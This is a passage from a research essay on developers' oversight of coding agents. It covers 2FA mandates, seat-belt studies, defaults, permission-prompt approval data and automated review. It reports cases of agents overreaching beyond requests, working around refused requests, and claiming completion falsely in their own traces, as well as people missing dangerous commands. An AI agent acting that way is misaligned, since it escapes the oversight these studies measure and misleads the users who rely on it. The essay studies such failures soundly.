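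GitHub is a clearer case of a mandate. Two-factor login had been optional for years, and in May 2022 about 16.5% of GitHub's active users had it, according to the company's *Software security starts with the developer*. In March 2023, GitHub began requiring it of code contributors, one group at a time. *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (GitHub, 2024) reports that nearly 95% of those who received the requirement in 2023 enrolled. This refutes the strong version as a general claim.

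However, the two percentages describe different populations. GitHub first applied the requirement to people whose privileges or activities made their accounts important, and they probably had more to lose than the average user. Among all active contributors, including those not yet under the requirement, adoption rose by 54%. If 16.5% of them had used two-factor login beforehand, the new figure would be only about 25%. The mandate was therefore very effective where GitHub applied it, but most other contributors may still not have used two-factor login.

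Better messages would probably have achieved much less. The best of Facebook's prompts raised clicks by just over 30%. Even if a prompt had raised adoption by as much, GitHub's rate would have gone only from 16.5% to about 21%.

Package registries, where developers download other people's code, followed a similar course. In May 2022, 6.44% of users of npm, GitHub's JavaScript registry, had two-factor login. npm required it first for the maintainers of the most widely used packages. By November, the rule covered every package with more than a million weekly downloads or 500 dependents (GitHub, *High-impact package maintainers now require 2FA*, 2022).

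PyPI, the registry for Python, introduced two-factor login in 2019. The share of logins that used it rose from about 2% in May to 12% in early August, although some users may have just been testing the feature. *2FA Required for PyPI* (Fiedler, 2024) describes the promotion that followed, which included blog posts, podcasts, emails and an offer of 4,000 free hardware keys. Since January 2024, everyone who uploads files or manages a project on PyPI has had to use two-factor login. The long campaign may have made the requirement easier to accept, and the registries' experience cannot show how a mandate would have fared without one.

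Trusted publishing, a related control, remained voluntary for longer. It lets a registry accept new versions from a specified automated build, so developers do not have to store a long-lived access token that someone could steal. PyPI has offered it since April 2023, and over 20% of uploads used it in 2025, according to PyPI (2025). That is respectable for an optional control that takes some setup, but up to four-fifths of uploads still lacked the protection.

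npm added trusted publishing in July 2025, and GitHub meant to let its use grow "organically". Two months later, a self-replicating program called Shai-Hulud spread through compromised maintainers' accounts, and GitHub removed more than 500 infected packages. In GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*, the company responded with plans for stricter publishing rules. The attack also shows that a high rate of two-factor login does not guarantee safety, since attackers can phish some kinds of login code or steal a token that works without one.

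### Support costs, lockouts and departures

Support tickets about two-factor login fell by a third at GitHub when it made a second factor mandatory, even though the mandate gave users one more thing to lose. GitHub credits its redesign of enrolment and support before and during the rollout. For example, it asked users to check their setup after 28 days, which helped 25% of them correct a mistake or replace a lost factor before the problem locked them out.

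PyPI, which depends heavily on volunteers, had more difficulty. Maria (2026) reports in *Dispatch from PyPI Land* that account recovery requests were four months behind when she became PyPI's first support specialist in July 2024. PyPI resolved 725 requests in the rest of that year and 2,221 in 2025, roughly one for every 450 users. By then the backlog was gone and a first response took 1.5 days on average. The universal requirement probably added to the workload, but these figures don't separate its effect from those of faster processing or user growth.

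A lockout can be serious. In *PyPI account recovery process triaging on halt*, Tarek says he broke his phone, found his backup codes corrupted and could not update his packages for over three months. If someone had found a security flaw in one of them, he could not have released a fix. Another participant pointed out that many services solve this problem by letting users reset the second factor by email. This saves work for support staff but may give attackers an easier way in.

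PyPI (2023) acknowledges that some developers also chose to distribute their code elsewhere when it announced its first mandate, for the most downloaded 1% of projects. The maintainer of atomicwrites, a popular package, tried to escape the rule by deleting the package and uploading it again, which reset its status as a critical project. According to Talk Python, this broke the software of anyone who relied on an older version, until PyPI restored the deleted files. Developers still created more than 130,000 new projects on PyPI in 2025, so there was no general departure, but PyPI could have lost some valuable projects.

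### Seat belts

Seat belts provide a longer record, and researchers have measured how education, reminders, laws and enforcement affect their use. American cars have had front seat belts as standard since the 1960s, but in the early 1980s, after years of publicity, only about 14% of drivers wore them. New York introduced the first state law requiring their use in 1984, other states followed, and national use now exceeds 90%.

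Robertson, Kelley and colleagues (1974) tested education by itself in *A controlled study of the effect of television messages on safety belt use*. They used a cable television system that could send different advertisements to households in the same area, and showed one group messages about seat belts for nine months. Observers then recorded which drivers wore belts and used number plates to identify each driver's group. The messages had no detectable effect on belt use.

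Reminders did better. Williams, Wells and Farmer (2002), in *Effectiveness of Ford's belt reminder system in increasing seat belt use*, studied a chime and flashing light that continued intermittently until the driver buckled up. Of drivers whose cars had the system, 76% wore a belt, compared with 71% of those whose cars did not. For laws and enforcement, the best summary is by Dinh-Zarr, Sleet and colleagues (2001), in *Reviews of evidence regarding interventions to increase the use of safety belts*:

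| Measure | Effect on belt use | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Television messages | None detected | Robertson and colleagues |
| Persistent reminder in the car | 5 points | Williams and colleagues |
| Belt law, compared with no law | 33 points (median) | Dinh-Zarr and colleagues |
| Law that lets police stop a driver for this alone, compared with a weaker law | 14 points (median) | Dinh-Zarr and colleagues |
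| Extra enforcement, such as checkpoints | 16 points (median) | Dinh-Zarr and colleagues |

The table somewhat exaggerates the advantage of laws over reminders, because the reminder study took place when most drivers already wore belts. The remaining 29% were probably the hardest to persuade, and about a sixth of them buckled up because of the reminder. A law that raised use from 30% to 63% would get nearly half of non-wearers to buckle up. That is still a much larger effect, and the results for enforcement suggest that it depends partly on the risk of a fine.

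Fatal injuries fell by less than the rise in belt use predicted. A seat belt cuts a front-seat occupant's risk of death by about 45%, so a rise in use from 30% to 63% should cut deaths by about 17%. Dinh-Zarr and colleagues found a median fall of 9%. One likely reason for the gap is that the estimates for deaths and belt use come from partly different studies. Another is that the drivers most prone to crashes were the slowest to comply. A mandate for coding agents could have the same weakness if the most reckless developers were also the most determined to avoid it.

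### Why people keep defaults

Most people keep a default even when they are free to refuse it, as households did in the Sacramento electricity trial. One reason is that people put off decisions that have no deadline. They may also take the preset option as advice from someone who knows more than they do. Changing a setting also takes effort, even if only to find it.

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies and found that defaults had a substantial effect on average. But results varied widely, and some defaults had no effect or backfired. Defaults tended to work better when people could take them as a recommendation, or when the preset option felt like something they already had.

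These mechanisms also suggest when a default will fail to protect people. Inertia tends to keep a control on if it works quietly, but one that interrupts a developer every few minutes gives her repeated reasons to turn it off. She is less likely to follow the implied advice if she thinks the vendor chose the setting for its own benefit. Effort can keep her from opting out, but if the vendor makes opting out very laborious, the default is effectively a mandate. A vendor also cannot easily preset a control that needs information only the user has, such as which folders a sandbox should let an agent access.

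One solution is to block everything by default and let users list exceptions. Packages on npm can include scripts that run automatically when a developer installs them, and Shai-Hulud used these scripts to spread. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) announced that version 12 of npm's installation tool would stop running them unless the developer's project allowed it. The preceding version warned developers about the change and could list the scripts that version 12 would block. This visibility helped developers prepare for the new default, but those who ignored the warnings would still be protected when they upgraded. InfoQ (2026) notes that many of GitHub's security changes between March and July 2026 similarly altered defaults instead of adding options.

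Browser makers have also moved from optional protection to defaults. Since 2022, Chrome has had a setting, "Always Use Secure Connections", that makes it ask permission before opening a site over an unencrypted connection. Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) announced in *HTTPS by default* that the setting would be on by default for public sites. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) report in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that Google first turned it on for users who had chosen enhanced protection and had extended it to everyone by 21 October 2026.

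This default enables a warning, so its benefit depends on how people respond to it. Habituation should be less of a problem than with more frequent warnings. According to *Google Chrome is done warning you about insecure websites after the fact* (Oberoi, 2026), Chrome does not repeatedly ask about sites a user has approved, and Google expects most people to see few warnings or none.

Timing made Chrome's switch to secure connections by default possible. Engadget's *Google Chrome will finally default to secure HTTPS connections starting in April* reports that by 2020 secure connections already accounted for 95 to 99% of page visits in Chrome, and that progress then stalled. Had Google changed the default when much of the web was still unencrypted, people would have seen constant warnings and many would probably have turned the setting off. A strict default is easier to introduce once most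 of what it would block has disappeared, and visibility and voluntary change may have caused much of that decline.

### When people work around a requirement

In *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) make the best-known argument against imposing many mandates. They interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security rules. Employees weighed the effort a rule demanded against its benefits to themselves and their employer, and would tolerate some inconvenience for the company's sake. Beautement and colleagues compare this tolerance to a budget. Each rule uses some of it, and once it runs out, people look for ways around further rules.

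If this is right, a mandate can appear to succeed while weakening other protections. A developer tired of frequent logins may approve her agent's next request without reading it. The figures from GitHub and PyPI would not show this, because they cover only the control each service required. The idea resembles Herley's argument that rejecting security advice can be rational, but it concerns the combined burden of many rules rather than the burden of each one. Seventeen interviews can show that employees reason this way, but not how large the budget is or whether effort spent on one rule reduces compliance with another.

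Users sometimes work around a requirement because they object to how it is enforced rather than to the requirement itself. From the 1974 model year, American regulators in effect required many new cars to have an interlock that prevented them from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts. *Safety belt use in automobiles with starter-interlock and buzzer-light reminder systems* (Robertson, 1975) found that about 59% of drivers wore belts in these cars, compared with about 28% in the previous year's models, which had only a buzzer and light. But a bag of shopping on the passenger seat could also stop the car from starting. Many owners disconnected the interlock, and Congress soon barred regulators from requiring it. A decade later, states began to require drivers to wear belts, and these laws lasted, so drivers had evidently objected more to the interlock than to the belt.

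npm's automation tokens are a similar case, except that the registry itself provided the workaround. Developers often have an automated build publish new versions, but a build cannot tap a security key. npm therefore offered tokens that skipped two-factor login, and a thief who obtained one could create more tokens or add a maintainer to a package. GitHub has since restricted what they can do. GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) ended their use for managing accounts and packages, and the company is aiming to end direct publishing with them in January 2027.

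To replace them, GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) introduced tokens that let a build submit a new version, which a maintainer must then approve for release with two-factor login. If developers stop seeking ways around the second factor once they have this practical alternative, the old design was probably the cause, but if they continue, the requirement itself may demand too much of them.

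The atomicwrites episode is harder to blame on bad design. PyPI accepted free authenticator apps and offered maintainers of critical projects free hardware keys, so the practical burden was fairly small. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) supported the mandate but recognised that maintainers may object to such rules as an unpaid guarantee they never agreed to give, a problem better software cannot solve. PyPI replies that a compromised package also harms individual developers, who have less help than companies in detecting and repairing the damage. That is a good reason to restrict how people publish code, but a weaker one for regulating what they do on their own machines.

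Token compliance, in which people do the minimum without becoming much safer, seems to have been less common with two-factor login than critics of mandates might expect. PyPI's rule accepts codes from an app, which a fake website can steal, but by the end of 2025 more than 52% of active users had enabled a second factor that resists this kind of theft. At GitHub, the share of second factors that relied on text messages, one of the weaker options, fell by almost 25% between early 2023 and early 2024. Both services encouraged the stronger methods, and PyPI made codes less convenient by adding an email check, so people may have chosen the safer methods partly because they were easier to use.

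### Who can require anything of an individual developer

A developer without an employer still depends on several organisations, and each can set conditions for what it provides:

| Who | What they can require | Where their power ends |
|---|---|---|
| Toolmaker | Conditions for running its agent, such as a sandbox for bypass mode | She can switch tools or, if the code is open, remove the check |
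| Model provider | An account, terms of use and limits on requests | It sees requests to the model, not most settings on her laptop |
| Code host | Two-factor login and checks on submitted code | It has no control over code she keeps to herself |
| Package registry | Two-factor login and human approval of releases | She can distribute her code elsewhere |
| Client | Any control written into a contract | It may be unable to check, and personal projects have no client |
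| Law | Duties backed by penalties | Authorities can rarely observe what she does on her own computer |

These organisations can most easily enforce rules about actions on their own systems. GitHub can require two-factor login because people log in to its servers, but it cannot normally tell whether the agent that wrote a piece of code ran in a sandbox. Premise 5 is therefore wrong about accounts and publishing, where mandates have reached many developers who have no employer. It is closer to the truth for controls on a developer's own machine, although a toolmaker can enforce some of these through the agent itself.

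A rule about publishing can still limit the harm an agent does to others. An agent with one of npm's stage-only tokens can prepare a malicious or faulty version of a package, but a maintainer must approve it before anyone can install it. The agent can still use the token to mark existing versions as deprecated, and the approval requirement doesn't protect the files on the developer's laptop.

Laws can also regulate toolmakers instead of users. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, most of whose duties apply from December 2027, requires manufacturers to sell software with secure default settings, except for some custom-made products. It covers a developer who sells her own software, but does not regulate how she runs the agent that helps her write it. It largely exempts open-source software that is not supplied commercially.

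Safety requirements are hardest to enforce on a developer who runs an open-source agent with a downloaded model on her own computer. She needs no account with a toolmaker or model provider, and she can delete any check she dislikes from the agent's code. No code host or registry is involved until she publishes something. But the agent's maintainers can still give it safe default settings, which will stay in place unless she knows about them and takes the trouble to change them.

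## What developers approve when they run coding agents

A permission prompt is an almost pure example of visibility. It shows the developer one action before the agent takes it and stops the work until she answers, so she can hardly overlook it. If seeing what a system does leads people to make safer choices, developers should refuse dangerous actions when prompted.

### Approvals, plans and standing permissions

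Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and Anthropic suspects that many of them click without reading. The approval rate alone doesn't prove this, because a careful reviewer could approve even more. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who refused only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9%. Users refuse 3%, which is 30 times as many, perhaps because they often dislike the agent's approach. Judging how well they review prompts would require knowing whether they refuse the dangerous actions.

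When Claude Code proposes a plan before starting a task, users reject it 39% of the time, so they are evidently willing to say no to the agent. Developers see a plan when they are already thinking about what they want, whereas a prompt interrupts them to approve a single command. But a plan also gives them more to disagree with, and rejecting one may be a way of asking for a better one, so attention doesn't fully explain why users reject plans more often than prompts.

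Many developers have set their coding agents to ask for approval less often. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules broad enough to have nearly the same effect. The share with allow-rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

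These figures are a problem for premise 4, that the change lasts. These developers stopped the prompts from appearing, which goes further than getting used to them. Prompts were the default at the time, so many users also changed a default, probably because it interrupted them so often.

The 25% is a share of sessions, not people, so a fairly small group of heavy users could account for much of it. Some of these users presumably work in isolated environments, where Anthropic recommends bypass mode.

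### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic also tested directly whether people notice a dangerous request. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in an environment set up for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

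The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while automated review blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's totals also show how far the two overlapped:

| | Automated review blocked it | Automated review allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%), so human approval added almost nothing to automated review in this test.

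Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This decline resembles the habituation of the students who installed apps in the experiment by Vance and colleagues. But the testers who clicked fastest could also have accumulated the most prompts, which may explain part of the decline. Even early in a session, testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands, so fatigue during the session cannot explain most of the failures. Testers may have picked up the habit of approving prompts in their own work, or may not have understood the commands.

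The testers had no files or credentials of their own at risk, and they were paid to do the task. In one of the browser studies described earlier, people who used their own accounts were less likely to dismiss a warning. A developer also knows her own project, so an odd command may stand out more. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often developers catch dangerous commands in their own work. It does show that people can approve a clearly dangerous command even when a prompt displays it and waits for their answer.

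People supervise agents much better in some conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach. They also treated overreach differently depending on its consequences. While 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport, only 21% allowed a public post saying that the user was travelling.

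Several differences could explain why these participants did so much better than Anthropic's testers. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount of money involved. Overreach was common, at 39% of actions, and the study took about 11 minutes. Participants therefore had less time to tire and more reason to stay alert than someone looking for one bad command among dozens of harmless ones.

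Yan also tested whether people do better when they set rules in advance. Another group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them as prompts. The share of overreaching actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than in the group asked to approve every action. Participants had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. Yan recruited part of the rule-setting group separately after the random assignment, which weakens the comparison. Still, the result shows that requiring approval gives little protection if people approve most of what they see.

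Automated review's score also depends on the test. In an earlier evaluation by Anthropic, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the company's own agents had overstepped. Anthropic acknowledged that automated review was "arguably a regression" for users who check every action carefully, but the tester experiment gives some reason to doubt that many users do.

Anthropic also has some evidence from real projects. Its safety systems flagged some sessions in May and June 2026, and a model graded the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. These developers had their own work at stake, which answers one objection to the experiment. But they also chose how to run the agent, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

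### What a prompt leaves out

A permission prompt does little to remedy ignorance (premise 2), because it usually leaves the developer to work out what the command will do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in current products show only a one-line raw command. Plans and previews of file changes give the user more information, but these prompts rarely include them.

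An approval prompt can leave out information that matters more than the command it shows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a routine request to build a project. If the project depends on a malicious package, the build may read the developer's private login key. A developer could read the whole prompt and still have no reason to refuse it.

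Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them, or 36%. In 80 cases, actions ran without individual approval, and in 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. Some reports fell into both groups. Switched-off prompts were a more common factor than uninformative ones, although people may switch prompts off partly because they are uninformative. The reports do not measure how often prompts prevent harm, because a developer who refuses a bad command has little reason to report it.

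Developers learn about an agent mainly from the changes it makes and the records of its work. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73.9% of respondents checked the agent's changes by hand and 67% looked at its reasoning, logs or sequence of steps. Interviewees in the same study were less sure how the agent chose its actions, where their data went and what its subagents, the helper agents it starts, were doing. One said, "I only understand the output". Another found individual permission messages easy to understand but no longer knew what the agent was doing after bypassing them.

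Users' ignorance (premise 1) is therefore uneven. Developers may know exactly which lines of code changed but not which files the agent read, because reading a file doesn't change the code. In the same survey, 45.8% of respondents wanted to see more clearly what the agent had accessed.

Respondents also said they paid more attention to riskier requests. About three-quarters said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than others, and 63.6% took more care when a request was unexpected. Nearly half said they read permission requests carefully, while a third skimmed them and a fifth approved them by default. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, far below what would be expected if self-described careful readers caught most of them. The two groups are different, so the comparison is loose, but it is a reason to treat such answers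 with caution.

### Do experienced users watch less or watch better?

People who use Claude Code more give it more freedom. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without manual approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the period from when the agent starts working until it stops.

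One explanation is that experienced users, having seen hundreds of harmless requests, no longer think checking is worth the trouble. Salerno and colleagues quote an interviewee who, after many similar requests, "stopped caring". Experienced users' more frequent interruptions need not contradict this, because users who let the agent run have to interrupt it to correct it, whereas those who approve each action can refuse one. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which require more correction.

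Anthropic prefers the explanation that experienced users use their attention better, watching the overall direction of the work and intervening when it goes wrong instead of checking each step. The high rejection rate for plans fits this explanation, since a plan lets the developer judge the direction before work begins. If Anthropic is right, a high approval rate is a poor measure of oversight, and requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

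Developers' reasons for interrupting agents suggest that they mostly attend to the quality of the work. In Anthropic's analysis, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found in a survey that 65% of developers intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

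Interrupting works well against a mistake that develops slowly, such as a misguided redesign, because the developer can stop the agent and keep most of her work. It works much less well against a command that deletes a folder or uploads a password, which may finish before she can react. Interrupting also requires her to be watching. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% exceeded 45 minutes in early January 2026, and few people would watch an agent continuously for that long.

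The figures also may not show individual users changing. People who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to continue, and may have been more trusting from the start. Anthropic adds that new users began with manual approval by default, so part of the increase may come from people discovering a setting they would always have preferred. A better test would repeat the tester experiment with experienced users working in their usual way, and measure how often they stopped a simulated dangerous action in time.

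### Developers who have heard of incidents

In a survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew what could go wrong with agents tended to be less careful, the opposite of what we would expect if ignorance kept people from using agents safely. The survey covered 203 developers, about a third of whom answered as freelance or independent developers. Of the 203, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets or other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

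Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a concerning practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. Heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more freely, so Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, as well as how they had been recruited. The adjusted odds ratio was 2.76 (95% confidence interval 1.32 to 5.78). Starting from 43%, that corresponds to about 68%, so the adjustment hardly changed the gap.

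Knowing about incidents probably did not make these developers careless. Those who let agents do more may follow news about agents more closely or may have had more incidents of their own, and the adjustment would only partly account for these differences. Both groups also reported their own behaviour, and one may have been more candid. The result still does not support premise 3, that better-informed users make safer choices. Most respondents were very or extremely concerned about leaked secrets and unsafe commands, but greater concern was not significantly associated with using any of the safeguards in the survey.

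Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review. This is some evidence against the idea that these developers save their attention for the riskiest moments, although the survey did not measure how well they monitored the agent after approval.

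One particular habit was associated with more care. Developers who inspected diffs, which display code changes line by line, were less likely to approve four types of action without close review:

- reading secrets or other sensitive files
- accessing personal, customer or regulated data
- changing production or deployment settings
- running destructive or privileged commands

Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. These developers might be more careful in general, but then one would expect careful code reviewers to approve actions more carefully too. The finding is tentative because only six of the 76 associations the researchers tested were statistically significant. One of the six ran in the opposite direction, with developers who consulted documentation being more likely to let agents read sensitive files without close review.

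Only 20% of respondents logged or audited their agents' actions, compared with 63% who required approval or warnings before risky actions and 53% who restricted what the agent could access. The 20% is low given how many people in the survey by Salerno and colleagues wanted a record they could check later, though the two samples differ and some tools save a record without the developer thinking of it as logging.

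### Why watching can make an agent seem safer

Seeing more of what an agent does can lower a developer's estimate of the risk even when everything she sees is accurate. Suppose that one action in 2,000 is harmful and that she watches 500 actions closely. The probability that she sees no harm is

(1 − 1/2,000)^500 ≈ 0.78.

Out of 100 developers in her position, about 78 would see no harmful actions in 500 and would underestimate the risk if they judged only by what they had seen. The other 22 would see at least one, which would suggest a risk at least four times too high. The average of all 100 developers' observations would be right. A developer would have to watch almost 1,400 actions to have an even chance of seeing a harmful one. If she recognised only half of the harmful actions, the chance of noticing none in 500 would rise from 78% to 88%.

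A clean record is evidence of safety, so she can reasonably relax somewhat. After 500 harmless actions, she can practically rule out a one-in-20 risk of harm per action. But she cannot rule out a risk of one in 200, which is ten times the assumed rate, because she would still have an 8% chance of seeing no harm. If she concludes that the risk is close to zero, reading prompts will not seem worth the effort, however large the possible loss, for the reasons described earlier.

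Psychologists have studied this difference between learning about a risk and experiencing it. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues distinguished choices based on stated odds from those based only on personal experience, such as deciding whether to back up a computer's hard drive.

People can make opposite choices depending on whether they read the odds or learn them from experience. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) describes a choice between a certain loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32. Most people accept the certain loss when they read the odds, but most take the gamble when they have to learn the odds by sampling the outcomes. Across many experiments, choices based on description and experience differed by an average of 13.3 percentage points when the rare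 event had a probability of 5% or less. Developers face a similar choice with approval prompts, because reading each one takes a little time and occasionally prevents a large loss.

Researchers disagree about the cause of the difference. Some attribute it to small samples, which often miss rare events, as in the calculation above. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people give rare events too little weight even apart from this sampling error. If small samples were the whole cause, a developer's judgement of a coding agent should improve as she watched more of its actions. If people also underweight rare events that they have seen, even a long and complete record might leave her too confident.

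Developers may give more weight to a rare harm if it is severe. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* reports an experiment in which people learned from experience and underweighted a rare outcome less when it was also extreme. A developer whose agent has deleted irreplaceable files may therefore remember it for a long time. However, the experiment used simple choices with clear outcomes, whereas an agent's mistake may go unnoticed for weeks.

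The distinction between description and experience may also help explain Wu and colleagues' findings. Their question about incidents did not separate developers who had only heard about one from those whose own agent had caused one. A developer can learn from a news story about a deleted drive that such accidents happen, but not how likely one is in her own work. If she has watched her agent take hundreds of harmless actions, she may reasonably trust her own experience more than the story, and still underestimate the risk.

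But stories do seem to affect some people. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said that reading "horror stories" about agents had made them more cautious. This was the Codex user mentioned at the start, whose agent had worked around refused requests, so that experience may have contributed as much as the stories. A survey could separate the two influences by asking developers whether their own agent had ever caused harm, then comparing the approvals of those who said yes with the approvals of those who had only heard of such cases.

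## What helps people catch an agent's mistakes

Permission prompts may fail because they show the wrong information in the wrong form. If so, the experiment with 1,053 testers is evidence only against one poor display, and a better one might still correct people's beliefs and lead them to safer choices.

A display might help a developer notice an error or judge correctly whether the agent's work is sound, or it might lead her to choose a stronger control afterwards, such as a sandbox. Each can happen without the others. She might notice an odd step and wrongly decide that it is harmless, or catch and repair a serious mistake but leave the agent's permissions as they were. Only choosing and keeping a stronger control counts as adoption, but most research on displays for agents concerns noticing and judging.

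### Redesigning the record of an agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, a computer-use agent that operates a web browser for the user. Its trace contains the plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots.

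In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and checked the results. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common error, which occurred six times, was that the agent failed to find the child's price and estimated one. Only three participants noticed this. Many participants found the trace long and repetitive.

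The second study therefore tested three shorter summaries of finished tasks. A flowchart showed the sequence of steps, a short text linked its statements to screenshots, and a checklist set out what the task required and what the agent had assumed. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. The checklist also took the longest to use. The gap between the flowchart and the checklist is only six judgements, and each summary came with different tasks, so the checklist's tasks may have been easier.

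Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this mistake, because the steps can make sense even when the agent carried one out badly.

For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the full trace and linked each item to its evidence. Twelve new participants judged four finished tasks with this display and four with the standard trace. Half of the agent's answers were wrong.

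The results are given as Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference between two averages as a multiple of the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual results:

*g* = (new average − old average) ÷ standard deviation × correction for small samples.

For example, participants who correctly identified a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the standard one. Dividing the difference of −41 seconds by the standard deviation of about 62 gives an effect size of −0.67, or −0.65 after the correction. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

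| Outcome | Standard trace | New display | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Correct judgements, all answers | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The new display seems to have helped people find errors faster without making their judgements much more accurate. But the gain in accuracy was only two more correct judgements out of 48, and its interval runs from a moderate loss to a large improvement, so the study does not rule out an effect on accuracy. Even the gain in speed could be due to chance. Participants could also do the tasks themselves in a browser, which may have hidden a difference between the displays.

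The result for confidence is more worrying, though it too is uncertain. With the standard trace, participants who accepted an answer were more confident when it was right (5.1) than when it was wrong (3.6). With the new display, these ratings were 4.7 and 4.8, so confidence no longer indicated which answers to recheck.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the checklist's green ticks contributed. The ticks were based on the agent's own account, so the checklist also ticked requirements that the trace wrongly described as complete. Presenting an agent's claims more clearly can therefore make the false ones more persuasive.

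### Defects that pass the tests

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) studied 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent, which wrote correct code for two. For another two, its code failed an automatic check, and a comment explained the problem. For the remaining two, its code had silent defects, meaning it passed the check but broke one of the task's requirements. The instructions warned participants that the check covered only basic functions.

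Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not fix it, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They readily recognised the failures that the check revealed. However, they could not move on until the code passed, so the experiment does not show how many people would have repaired the code after a message they could ignore.

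Few of the missed defects were due to a complete lack of checking. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did something beyond running the required check:

| What participants did | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked beyond the required test | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Recognised what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Fixed the defect after these steps | 26 |

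Participants fixed the other two defects with less targeted checks. They most often failed early, when they reran the supplied example or asked the agent to "check" its work without saying what might be wrong. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the error, because the balance should have been zero. A list of the agent's actions would probably not have helped, since writing a function and running the check would have looked normal.

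Programming skill seems to have mattered more than experience with agents. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of their silent defects and the six beginners fixed 17%, while people who often used agents did no better than others. This weakens the idea that people learn to supervise agents well just by using them.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but one of the 11 that came after a visible failure and then a correct task. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the decline is uncertain.

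Participants improved from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second, after learning how their first three solutions had done. They checked about as often as before, but their checks were better targeted. The study had no comparison group that went without these results, so practice may explain the improvement. If the results did help, they did so by showing people the mistakes they had missed, which a record of the agent's actions cannot do.

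### Where a diagram improved judgement

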